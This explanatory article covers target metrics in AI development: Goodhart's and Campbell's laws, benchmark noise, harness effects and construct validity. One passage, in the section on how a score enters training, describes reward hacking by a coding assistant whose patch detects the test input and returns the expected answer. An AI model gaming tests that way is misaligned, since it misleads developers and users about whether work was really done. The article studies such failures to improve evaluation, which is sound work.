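# Target metrics in AI development: how they guide improvement, how they are gamed and how they are validated

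## Goals, metrics and targets in AI development

Organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) improve their systems in small steps. They change something, measure the system again, and keep the change if the number they are tracking went up. That number may be a score on a standard test, a reward that a training program computes, a rating from users or a count of finished work. It stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether the system is useful to the people who rely on it. The two often rise together, but when they don't, a developer can spend months raising the number while the system gets no better, or gets worse.

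The problem is older than AI. Economists encountered it in monetary policy, and psychologists in schools and police departments. AI researchers adopted much of their vocabulary.

### A coding assistant and its score

Suppose a team wants to build a coding assistant that reads bug reports and changes the code to fix the bugs. The *goal* is the outcome the team wants, which is an assistant that fixes real bugs for real users. The team cannot easily observe this outcome. A patch (a proposed change to the code) that looks right at first may break something else months later, few users write back to report it, and an expert may need an hour to judge one difficult patch.

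The team collects 200 bugs that programmers have already fixed. For each bug, it stores the faulty code, the original bug report and a set of automatic tests that fail on the faulty code and pass on the fixed code. The assistant receives the faulty code and the report and writes a patch. A program then runs the tests on the patched code. If the patches pass the tests for 90 of the 200 bugs, the pass rate is 45%.

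A *metric* is a rule that turns observed behaviour into a number. In this example, the rule is to count the tasks on which every test passes and divide by 200. The metric is a *proxy* because the team uses it in place of a goal that it cannot measure directly. A *target* is a value of the metric that earns a reward for whoever reaches it, such as 60% if the head of the team promises that score by June and a bonus depends on it. A training process can also have a target.

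The fixed set of 200 tasks, together with its scoring rule, is a *benchmark*. Other teams can run their own assistants on it and compare results. SWE-bench, a well-known public benchmark, has this form. The *grader* is whatever decides that an answer counts as correct. Here it is the set of tests, and elsewhere it may be an answer key, a second model or a person. The *harness* is the software that runs the assistant on the benchmark. It supplies the instructions and tools, and limits the time and number of attempts. Newcomers tend to overlook the harness, but it can change the score. The same model might solve 90 tasks with one attempt at each and 110 with five, and although both counts would be correct, comparing them would mean very little.

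Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, express the relation between goal and proxy in symbols. Let *s* be a possible state of the system, here a possible version of the assistant. G(*s*) is the version's real worth, measured against the goal, and M(*s*) is its score on the proxy. The decision-maker does not know enough to act on G, so picks a threshold *c* and accepts any version for which M(*s*) ≥ *c*. If *c* is 60%, the team releases a version that scores 60% or more.

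The real value the team gets from this rule depends on how G and M are related among the versions that pass the threshold. But the team came to trust the benchmark by looking at earlier versions, most of which scored lower, and the rule doesn't guarantee that the same relation holds above the threshold.

### How a score enters training

A language model, the core of such an assistant, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. In the first stage of training, a program gives the model a stretch of existing text, compares the model's prediction with the fragment that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that fragment more probable. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text and code. Developers can then train the model in much the same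 way on a smaller set of good examples, such as bug reports paired with expert repairs.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on scores instead of the examples used in these earlier stages. The model attempts a task, the grader scores the attempt with a number called the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

Suppose the assistant writes eight patches for one bug, and three of them pass the tests. Each passing patch gets a reward of 1 and each failing patch gets 0, so the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Some common methods weight each patch by its reward minus this average. A passing patch gets a weight of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and a failing patch gets 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. The algorithm raises the probability of the passing patches and lowers that of the failing ones, in proportion to these weights, and moves on to the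 next bug.

Two of the three passing patches might repair the fault, while the third only checks for the exact input used in the test and returns the expected answer. All three would still get +0.625. The algorithm would strengthen the sham repair as much as the real ones, because its calculation includes only the reward, not the goal.

### Where a metric acts

Training is one of three places where a metric can shape an AI system. A metric used in training changes the system's parameters directly, usually without anyone reading its individual attempts.

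A metric also helps developers choose between versions. At the end of a training run, the team may have thirty candidates, which are snapshots from different stages of training with different instructions or tools. It runs the benchmark on all of them and keeps the one with the highest score. The person choosing could read some patches first, but with thirty candidates and a deadline, they are likely to rely on the score.

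People also use the pass rate to judge teams and companies. Managers assess the team by it, the company publishes it in its launch announcement, and customers and investors compare it with a rival's. People then have reasons to care about the number, such as pay and funding, that are unrelated to bugs.

These uses differ in *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard a process searches for options that score well on the metric. Picking the better of two versions exerts little pressure, while a training run that scores a million patches exerts a great deal. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the seriousness of the problem depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, and that this makes it especially critical for AI. The pressures also add up. If the team trains on its 200 tasks and then uses them to choose its release version, the score it advertises has already been through two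 rounds of selection.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of what can go wrong comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), a memoir of his career, describes how the statement came about. Around 1970 he helped to estimate how the amount of money in the British economy moved with incomes and interest rates, and the relationship looked quite stable. The Bank used this finding as one argument for abolishing its direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relationship would let it control the quantity of money through interest rates alone.

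The limits ended in 1971. Over the next two years, a broad measure of money, which included interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for, and the estimated relationship broke down. Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the reform itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much better interest rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it straight away. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart also noticed that such relationships became unreliable in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst breakdown almost always affected the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

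He turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Australia in 1975. In the original wording, which Manheim and Garrabrant reproduce, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". By 1997 he had dropped "tend to" from his own version, so that the regularity simply collapses. The earlier version is easier to defend, because narrow money in Britain remained predictable through the same years.

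Goodhart's law is a warning about genuine correlations, not spurious ones, as Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* Sales of wedding rings in April help to predict weddings in June and, somewhat less well, births a year or so later. If a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings, couples will marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation will break down, because it depended on the arrangements in force when the data were collected. Steele adds a qualification from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that a forecast can remain accurate after a change of policy if it takes into account how people will respond.

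Most people know the law in a different form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry on open research, attributes this sentence to *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Strathern got the idea from Keith Hoskin, who wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

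The popular sentence is broader than Goodhart's. He was writing about a relationship between two economic quantities and a government that relied on it. The later wording covers any measure at all, including an examination grade, and it makes the setting of a target the decisive event. In 1971 the Bank of England had set no target for broad money; it had only relied on the relationship. (Targets came later. The sterling crisis of 1976 led the government to publish targets for the growth of money, and in 1980 a new government made its target for broad money the centrepiece of its financial strategy. Broad money duly surged, and the matching surge in incomes never came.)

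### Campbell's law

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion in the same decade. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the two men with independent discoveries and puts Campbell first. Under Campbell's law, the more officials rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

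Goodhart's law concerns only the loss of a statistical regularity, when a number stops being informative. Campbell was also worried about damage to the activity being measured. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police department solves. Under pressure to raise it, some departments failed to record complaints, which made the statistic unreliable. The pressure also affected sentencing, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

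Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and it does not show how often such corruption happens, but his distinction is still useful. If the coding team's pass rate no longer tracks real repairs, the team has suffered the kind of loss Goodhart described, and a new set of tasks may restore the measurement. If the engineers have also stopped working on bugs unlike those in the benchmark, and training has left the assistant with a habit of writing patches that pass tests rather than fix bugs, the damage is the kind Campbell described. A new benchmark might reveal this damage, but the team would still have to retrain the assistant and do the neglected work.

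### Surrogation

People can also lose sight of a goal even when the measure is still statistically related to it. They start treating the measure as the goal itself, a habit called *surrogation*. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2019) describes how this starts in an organisation that tracks its progress by customer survey scores. Employees come to believe that the strategy is to raise the scores, when it was to serve customers well.

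Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler, the accounting researchers who coined the term, found that managers tend to favour the option that maximises a measure even when it works against the strategy the measure is meant to serve. Tying pay to the measure strengthened this tendency. But the tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and when they changed it so that maximising the measure left managers worse off, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation.

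In the coding team, surrogation would begin with a small error in wording. The assistant passes 60% of 200 selected tasks, and someone reports that it "fixes 60% of bugs". A colleague who accepts that report has no reason to check whether the task score matches the assistant's performance on real bugs.

### Three kinds of failure

"The metric failed" can describe three quite different events, and writers often run them together.

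The metric may have been invalid from the start. Perhaps the team drew its 200 bugs from tiny practice projects, or wrote tests that accept almost any patch. The pass rate would then have been a poor measure of the goal even before anyone tried to raise it. For this reason, Manheim treats specifying metrics closer to the true goal as a distinct problem. Goodhart's law does not apply to such a case, because the pass rate and the goal had no reliable relationship that could break down.

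A valid metric may also have lost its validity through optimisation. Among ordinary early versions, those with higher pass rates did fix more bugs. Training then favoured patches that satisfy the tests and do little else, though nobody intended this. Goodhart's broad money is an example. By his account, the banks were competing for business and had no plan to mislead the Bank of England. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can make the relationship between a metric and its goal collapse, one of which involves other parties with their own aims.

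Alternatively, somebody may have gamed the metric. *Metric gaming* means raising a metric in ways that do not serve the goal, and in the plainest cases it is deliberate. Campbell discussed a school experiment in Texarkana in which a company taught disadvantaged children for a fee that depended on their gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. They defended this by saying that the agreed goal had been defined as better scores on that test. An engineer who slips the 200 benchmark tasks into the assistant's training data is doing much the same.

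Suppose the team pays experts to check each version's repairs on a fresh sample of real bugs. These invented figures show what the team might find.

| Version | Pass rate on the benchmark | Real bugs fixed, if the metric was never valid | Real bugs fixed, if the metric was valid up to version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 19% | 27% |
| C | 50% | 22% | 34% |
| D | 70% | 20% | 33% |

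The team could have identified the metric that was never valid by checking the first three versions before setting any target. The last column is harder to interpret. Real repairs rise with the pass rate up to version C, then stall while the score jumps by twenty points. Either innocent over-optimisation or an engineer copying the tasks would produce this pattern, so the team has to read the patches and training records to tell which happened.

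An AI system can also game the metric itself. In *reward hacking*, the system earns a high score without doing the intended task, as in the patch that recognised the test's input. The term describes behaviour, and a high score does not show whether anything in the model corresponds to the contractors' intent in Texarkana.

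## How a target guides step-by-step improvement

Suppose the coding team has enlarged its benchmark to 500 tasks, and the assistant passes 400 of them, or 80%. An engineer suspects that the assistant starts editing before it has located the fault. She adds one instruction, to reproduce the bug before changing any code, and keeps the model, tools and time limit the same. The new version passes 410 of the same 500 tasks. The team has to decide whether to keep the instruction.

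Much of AI development repeats this loop. The score before the change, here 80%, is the *baseline*, and each round starts from whichever version the team kept. A round should test only one change. If the engineer had also doubled the time limit, nobody could tell which change produced the ten extra passes. However, a team that tests one change at a time will miss pairs of changes that help only when combined.

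Engineers call the process hill-climbing. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." He adds that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer method for it than for creating meaningful benchmarks.

### Plan, do, study, act

Manufacturers used a similar loop long before AI developers did. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control in Japan after the Second World War, promoted a four-step cycle called plan-do-study-act, which he credited to the physicist Walter Shewhart. A team first chooses a change and writes down what it expects to happen. It then tries the change, preferably on a small scale, and compares the result with the prediction. Finally, it adopts the change, drops it or repeats the cycle with a different one.

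The engineer's loop has the same steps, but it is easy to skip the prediction or the study. If her theory is right, the new passes should come mostly from bugs that are hard to locate, which she can check by reading the patches. If they come from one-line typing errors instead, her explanation is wrong even though the score went up, and the next change she bases on it will probably fail.

Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher, describes in *Benchmarking Culture* how the study step gets lost. He treats evaluation as measuring the gap between what people expect of a system and how it performs. To make evaluation fair and clear to everyone involved, people turn their expectations into numbers and average them over many cases. After that, he says, "everything becomes optimization".

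### The dispute over numerical targets

A team can measure, compare and keep what works without committing to a target such as 90% by June. Researchers who study organisations have argued for decades about whether such targets help.

Many experiments support the use of targets. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed 35 years of them in *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002). People with a specific, difficult goal did better than people told to do their best. In the meta-analyses they cite, the advantage ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect. In one field study, logging crews had been loading their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight. Latham and a colleague asked them to aim for 94%, and within months they reached about 90% with no extra pay.

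Locke and Latham also report that the effect is weaker on complex tasks. When people have not yet learned a complex task, a hard performance target can produce worse results than telling them to "do your best", because they scramble for results instead of working out a method. A goal of finding several good strategies works better in that situation. AI research resembles that situation much more than loading logs does.

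Deming wanted managers to abolish quotas and numerical goals. He argued in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) that results depend mostly on the system (the machines, materials and methods), which workers cannot change. People can meet a quota that exceeds what the system can deliver only by damaging the product or distorting the figures, and a quota below that level gives them a reason to stop early. At his seminars, he told volunteers to produce only white beads, then had them dip a paddle with fifty holes into a box where one bead in five was red. A foreman praised those who drew few red beads and scolded the rest. Drawing anywhere from 5 to 15 red beads is routine by chance alone, so the foreman was praising and scolding people for their luck.

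*Goals Gone Wild* (2009), by Lisa Ordóñez and three colleagues, describes the harms of goal-setting. In the early 1990s, the American retailer Sears gave its car repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour, and staff across the company overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. The article also describes an experiment in which people who had narrowly missed a specific goal were especially likely to overstate their results. It compares goal-setting to a prescription drug that needs careful dosing and supervision. Locke and Latham replied that year that their critics had relied on anecdotes and neglected most of the research.

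The two bodies of evidence conflict less than the tone of the exchange suggests. The experiments mostly measure performance on the targeted metric, which targets do raise. Ordóñez and her colleagues were concerned with what a target leaves out. The loggers' target, weight on the truck, was very nearly the goal itself, but the Sears target, revenue per hour, did not measure whether a car needed the repair. A benchmark pass rate also leaves out a great deal, so the loggers' success is weak support for using it as a target. Deming's point about luck applies even when the metric is sound.

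### What shared benchmarks achieved

Machine learning offers larger-scale evidence, because its researchers have competed over the same published scores for decades. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions and became the field's dominant method. Researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the previous best score. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis built a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the paper counts their 2024 Nobel Prize as the first for research driven by benchmarks.

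A benchmark can also discredit a line of work. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a speech recognition benchmark showed in 1987 that the most advanced AI of the day could not beat so-called dumb statistical methods, which helped cause a long slump in funding. The magazine credits the recovery to another benchmark, ImageNet, which tests whether a program can name the object in each of a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network with eight layers, later known as AlexNet, beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin, and much of the field switched to such networks.

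By 2019 researchers had been tuning their models against the same ImageNet test for most of a decade. This can fit a model to the particular test images without making it better at recognising objects. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building the test again. They took photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the original images, and paid online workers to confirm the labels, as the creators of ImageNet had done. This gave them a new test of 10,000 images. They then ran models from throughout those years of tuning on both tests.

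Scores fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test. The model with the highest original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking hardly changed, and AlexNet placed 64th on both tests. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. From AlexNet to that top model, scores rose 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on images that no developer of the models had seen. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test, the later models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concede that reuse could still have inflated every score by a similar amount.

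They attributed the drop to slightly harder images. They measured difficulty by the share of workers who agreed that a photograph matched its label. They then built three versions of the test from one pool of correctly labelled candidates, using different rules for how much agreement an image needed. Average scores differed by 14 points between the easiest and hardest versions.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in how the team had matched the new images to the old. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the agreement figure was noisy. The new candidates were on average less clear than the original photographs, so those that scored high had often done so by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. After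 they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained.

A careful attempt to reproduce the best-known benchmark in computer vision recovered the order of the models but not their scores. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's terms, a benchmark can work as a compass, which shows which of two models is better, without being a certificate of how good either one is. Developers improving a model step by step mainly need the compass, but when they quote a percentage in a launch announcement, they are using the benchmark as a certificate.

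Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Under statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test sets locked away, but they put them on the internet. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt points to ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy web images to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

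Hardt calls the success of benchmarks more a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson, and there is no history of machine learning without benchmarks to compare with ours. He also expects rankings to be less stable for language models. These models train on enormous collections of web text, and one may have seen more material resembling the test than another. Many of their benchmarks also combine a variety of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

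### Telling a gain from noise

An engineer comparing two versions of a model that differ by 2 points needs to know how much the score could have changed by chance. Knowing that the metric reliably ranks models many points apart is little help to her.

The usual method is to treat the 500 tasks as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score on the whole supply. For tasks marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of tasks. With a pass rate of 80% on 500 tasks, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the baseline is 80% ± 3.5 points.

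The difference between two versions' scores includes the error in both scores. If each version ran on its own 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, so a gain of 2 points would be smaller than one standard error.

But both versions ran on the same tasks, so Miller recommends comparing them task by task. Suppose they agree on 450 tasks, passing both or failing both. Of the other 50, the new version alone passes 30 and the old version alone passes 20. The team scores each task +1 if only the new version passes, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average is (30 − 20)/500 = 0.02, which is the 2-point gain. The variance is 50/500 − 0.02² = 0.0996, so the standard error is √(0.0996/500), or 1.4 points. This *paired comparison* removes the luck of drawing easy or hard tasks, which affects both versions alike.

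The result is still inconclusive, because the interval runs from −0.8 to +4.8 points. A score of 33 to 17 on the disputed tasks would have put the whole interval above zero. A score of 10 to 0, with agreement on all other tasks, would have done the same, because the gain would still be 2 points but the standard error would be only 0.6. The team can't tell that result from 30 to 20 using the two pass rates alone, so it has to keep the result of every task.

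It can also calculate beforehand how small a gain its benchmark can detect. With disagreement on a tenth of the tasks, Miller's formula implies that 500 tasks will reveal a true gain of 4 points about four times in five. Detecting a true gain of 2 points as reliably would take almost 2,000 tasks. In Miller's own example, which uses different assumptions, detecting a gain of 3 points takes 969 questions.

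Besides adding tasks, developers can reduce noise by averaging over repeated attempts at each task. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separated this noise from the noise that comes from the choice of questions, and found that the randomness of the answers was typically larger across a large number of paired comparisons. Wang tested two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that human reviewers have checked. With one answer per task, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. When he averaged each run over five successive snapshots, the gap rose to 3.5. For the coding team, if random answers account for three quarters of the variance, five attempts at each task would cut the standard error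 from 1.4 points to 0.9.

All of these formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but often they aren't. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the benchmark's tasks come from only 12 software projects, so an assistant that copes badly with one project may fail many of its tasks together. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the engineer's 1.4 points were too small by that much, the true figure would be between 2.3 and 3.5 points.

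The same work compares a model with itself, a check any team can copy. The true difference is zero, so any gap is noise. If a team runs its baseline twice and the score moves by 2 points, it can tell without any statistics that the engineer's 2 points may also be noise.

Testing many changes makes the problem worse. If the team keeps every change that raises the score, it will accept nearly half of the useless ones. Even if it keeps only changes whose 95% interval for the gain is wholly above zero, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of twenty useless changes will pass. A company that publishes the best of many variants benefits from the same luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their order hold only after an analyst has paired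 the models' results by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

Headline results can be far noisier than this. In early 2026 METR, which measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could handle programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little evidence for setting an upper limit. Lee accepts that the model was better than earlier ones, but argues that METR's chart could not show by how much.

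### When the set-up outweighs the gain

Statistics can't show whether the model improved if something else changed between the two measurements. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that prompts and sampling settings made little difference on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 science questions. One model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for so short a test. The harness mattered far more on SWE-bench Verified, where switching it moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. (Epoch AI writes "11%" and "15%"; The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives them as percentage points.) Either shift is more than five times the engineer's gain.

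The company that hosts a model can matter even more. The Decoder's reading of an Epoch AI chart is that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, and for this experiment Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers, which it normally avoids. Epoch AI's own set-up can also affect scores. It runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and it substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so a score from January and one from March may differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

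In July 2026 OpenAI applied the improvement loop to the harness. The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules an AI system must work out by playing. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a baseline of 13.3% on the public games for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Without retraining the model, OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Because OpenAI changed both settings together, the 25-point gain doesn't show how much each contributed.

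The gap was even wider for OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested it with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

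| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two most widely circulated figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points more with the Provider Adapter than it did with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

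Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the games ARC Prize does not release publicly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had printed the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large gain over Sol.

The right harness depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its maker's tools, and it now reports both. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its products because they match real use. That is a fair argument, but OpenAI also benefits from these settings, which tripled its scores. Epoch AI warns that fitting a harness to each model encourages developers to hill-climb on the evaluation itself.

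### What a usable target states

"Reach 85% on the benchmark" leaves most of these matters open. The coding team could write its target down like this, with invented figures.

| Part of the target | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 80%, the current version's average over five attempts at each of the 500 tasks |
| Smallest gain that counts | 3 points |
| Fixed set-up | The same tasks, harness version, tools, time limit, hosting company and number of attempts, with only the change under test allowed to differ |
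| Ceiling | 98%, because ten tasks do not run on the team's machines |
| Decision rule | Keep the change if the whole 95% interval lies above zero, reject it if the whole interval lies below 3 points, and otherwise stay with the old version |

The smallest gain that counts depends partly on value, since a tiny improvement may not justify a release. It also has to be large enough for the test to detect reliably. With a standard error of 0.9 points, the team would detect a true gain of 2.5 points about four times in five, so 3 points is a reasonable choice and 1 point is too small.

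Teams often set a target without considering the ceiling, the highest score they could achieve. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated two of its models in 2025. If a developer in that position counts the missing tasks as failures, its score cannot exceed 95.4%. A target above the ceiling is an impossible quota in Deming's sense. Scores already close to the ceiling leave almost no room to measure improvement, as when Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter at every level of effort.

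The team should choose the decision rule, and any guardrail metric that must not get worse, before it sees any results. Otherwise it can rerun a promising change until the interval is above zero by chance. The interval for the engineer's instruction runs from −0.8 to +4.8 points, which meets neither the condition for keeping the instruction nor the one for rejecting it. The team therefore keeps the old version. If the engineer still believes her theory, she can plan a larger test and fix its size in advance.

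## Designing a benchmark that measures the goal

The coding team now has a baseline, a margin of error and a decision rule for its 500 tasks. These won't help much if passing the tasks has little to do with fixing bugs for users. How closely the two are related depends on choices made while building the benchmark.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmark design as a sequence of steps. Researchers choose a *phenomenon*, the ability or quality they want to measure, and a *task* that should test it. They then score the answers with a metric and use the score to support a *claim* about the phenomenon. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the score supports that claim.

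### From phenomenon to claim

GSM8K, a widely used benchmark from 2021, is simple enough to show the whole chain. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer school word problems similar to "A baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls and sells 20. How many are left?" The metric is *exact match*, in which a program gives a point if the model's final answer is the same as the stored one, here 16. The claim is that a model with a high score is good at mathematical reasoning.

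Designing a benchmark can be hard because people disagree about what it should measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that education researchers disagree about what mathematical reasoning is, and that benchmark creators have different ideas of it. MATH's creators wrote about problem-solving abilities, while FrontierMath's were thinking of what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A model could do well on one and badly on the other even if neither benchmark is faulty. GSM8K's creators attributed its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a low score doesn't show which of the two a model lacks.

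The word problems also require arithmetic. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator for this but didn't build one into the benchmark, so another team's score may depend on whether it supplied one. The choice of problems matters too. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Success on AIME problems would not predict success with larger numbers, which language models have struggled with. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites experiments in which changing the names in arithmetic problems shifted scores drastically.

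Exact match scores only the final answer, not how the model reached it. A solution with two errors that cancel out gets full credit, and a sound solution with one slip at the end gets no more than a wrong guess would. A strict program may also reject "sixteen" when the stored answer is "16", and the stored answer may itself be wrong. Some benchmarks score the reasoning steps instead, but longer answers are harder and more expensive to mark.

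Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions, but they are more cautious about using the score to make claims about logical reasoning. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with harder problems. If a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. Human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems hardly test.

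### Six kinds of validity

Psychologists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They developed several ways to check whether a test works, and AI researchers have borrowed at least six of them.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look reasonable at first sight? | School word problems look like a fair test of mathematical reasoning, and a spelling quiz does not. |
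| Content | Do the tasks cover all the important parts of the phenomenon? | A "programming" benchmark with only Python tasks leaves out every other language. |
| Ecological | Do the tasks resemble real use? | Answering bar exam questions is a small part of what a lawyer would want from an assistant. |
| Predictive | Does the score forecast a later outcome that matters? | Models with higher medical exam scores should turn out to be more useful to doctors. |
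| Convergent | Does the score agree with other tests of the same thing? | Two benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should rank models in a similar order. |
| Discriminant | Does the score differ from tests of other things? | A benchmark of social bias should not simply reproduce the ranking from a reasoning benchmark. |

Researchers classify these kinds of validity differently. Bean and colleagues treat all six as evidence for construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues count construct validity as one of five kinds and place convergent and discriminant validity under it. Their five also include *consequential validity*, which concerns the effects of using a test. A benchmark of Olympiad problems would have poor consequential validity if researchers neglected other kinds of reasoning to raise their scores, a harm close to the one Campbell described.

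Researchers can check convergent and discriminant validity using only benchmark scores. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often produced quite different rankings. Capability benchmarks often failed to distinguish between abilities, because those for different abilities agreed as closely as those for the same ability. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, followed the reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks did. Companies releasing a model often report that score as their only measure of bias.

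These correlations are some evidence that a benchmark is faulty, but they don't prove it. Two tests of a vaguely defined concept may each measure a legitimate version of it, and few if any benchmarks have been validated well enough to serve as a reference. Model size may also explain why scores on different capability benchmarks are correlated. Kearns analysed a large collection of leaderboard results and found that size predicts performance very strongly. When he applied the statistics that psychologists use to extract abilities from test scores, the main "ability" appeared to be a stand-in for size. If bigger models do better at almost everything, even good tests of different abilities will rank models similarly.

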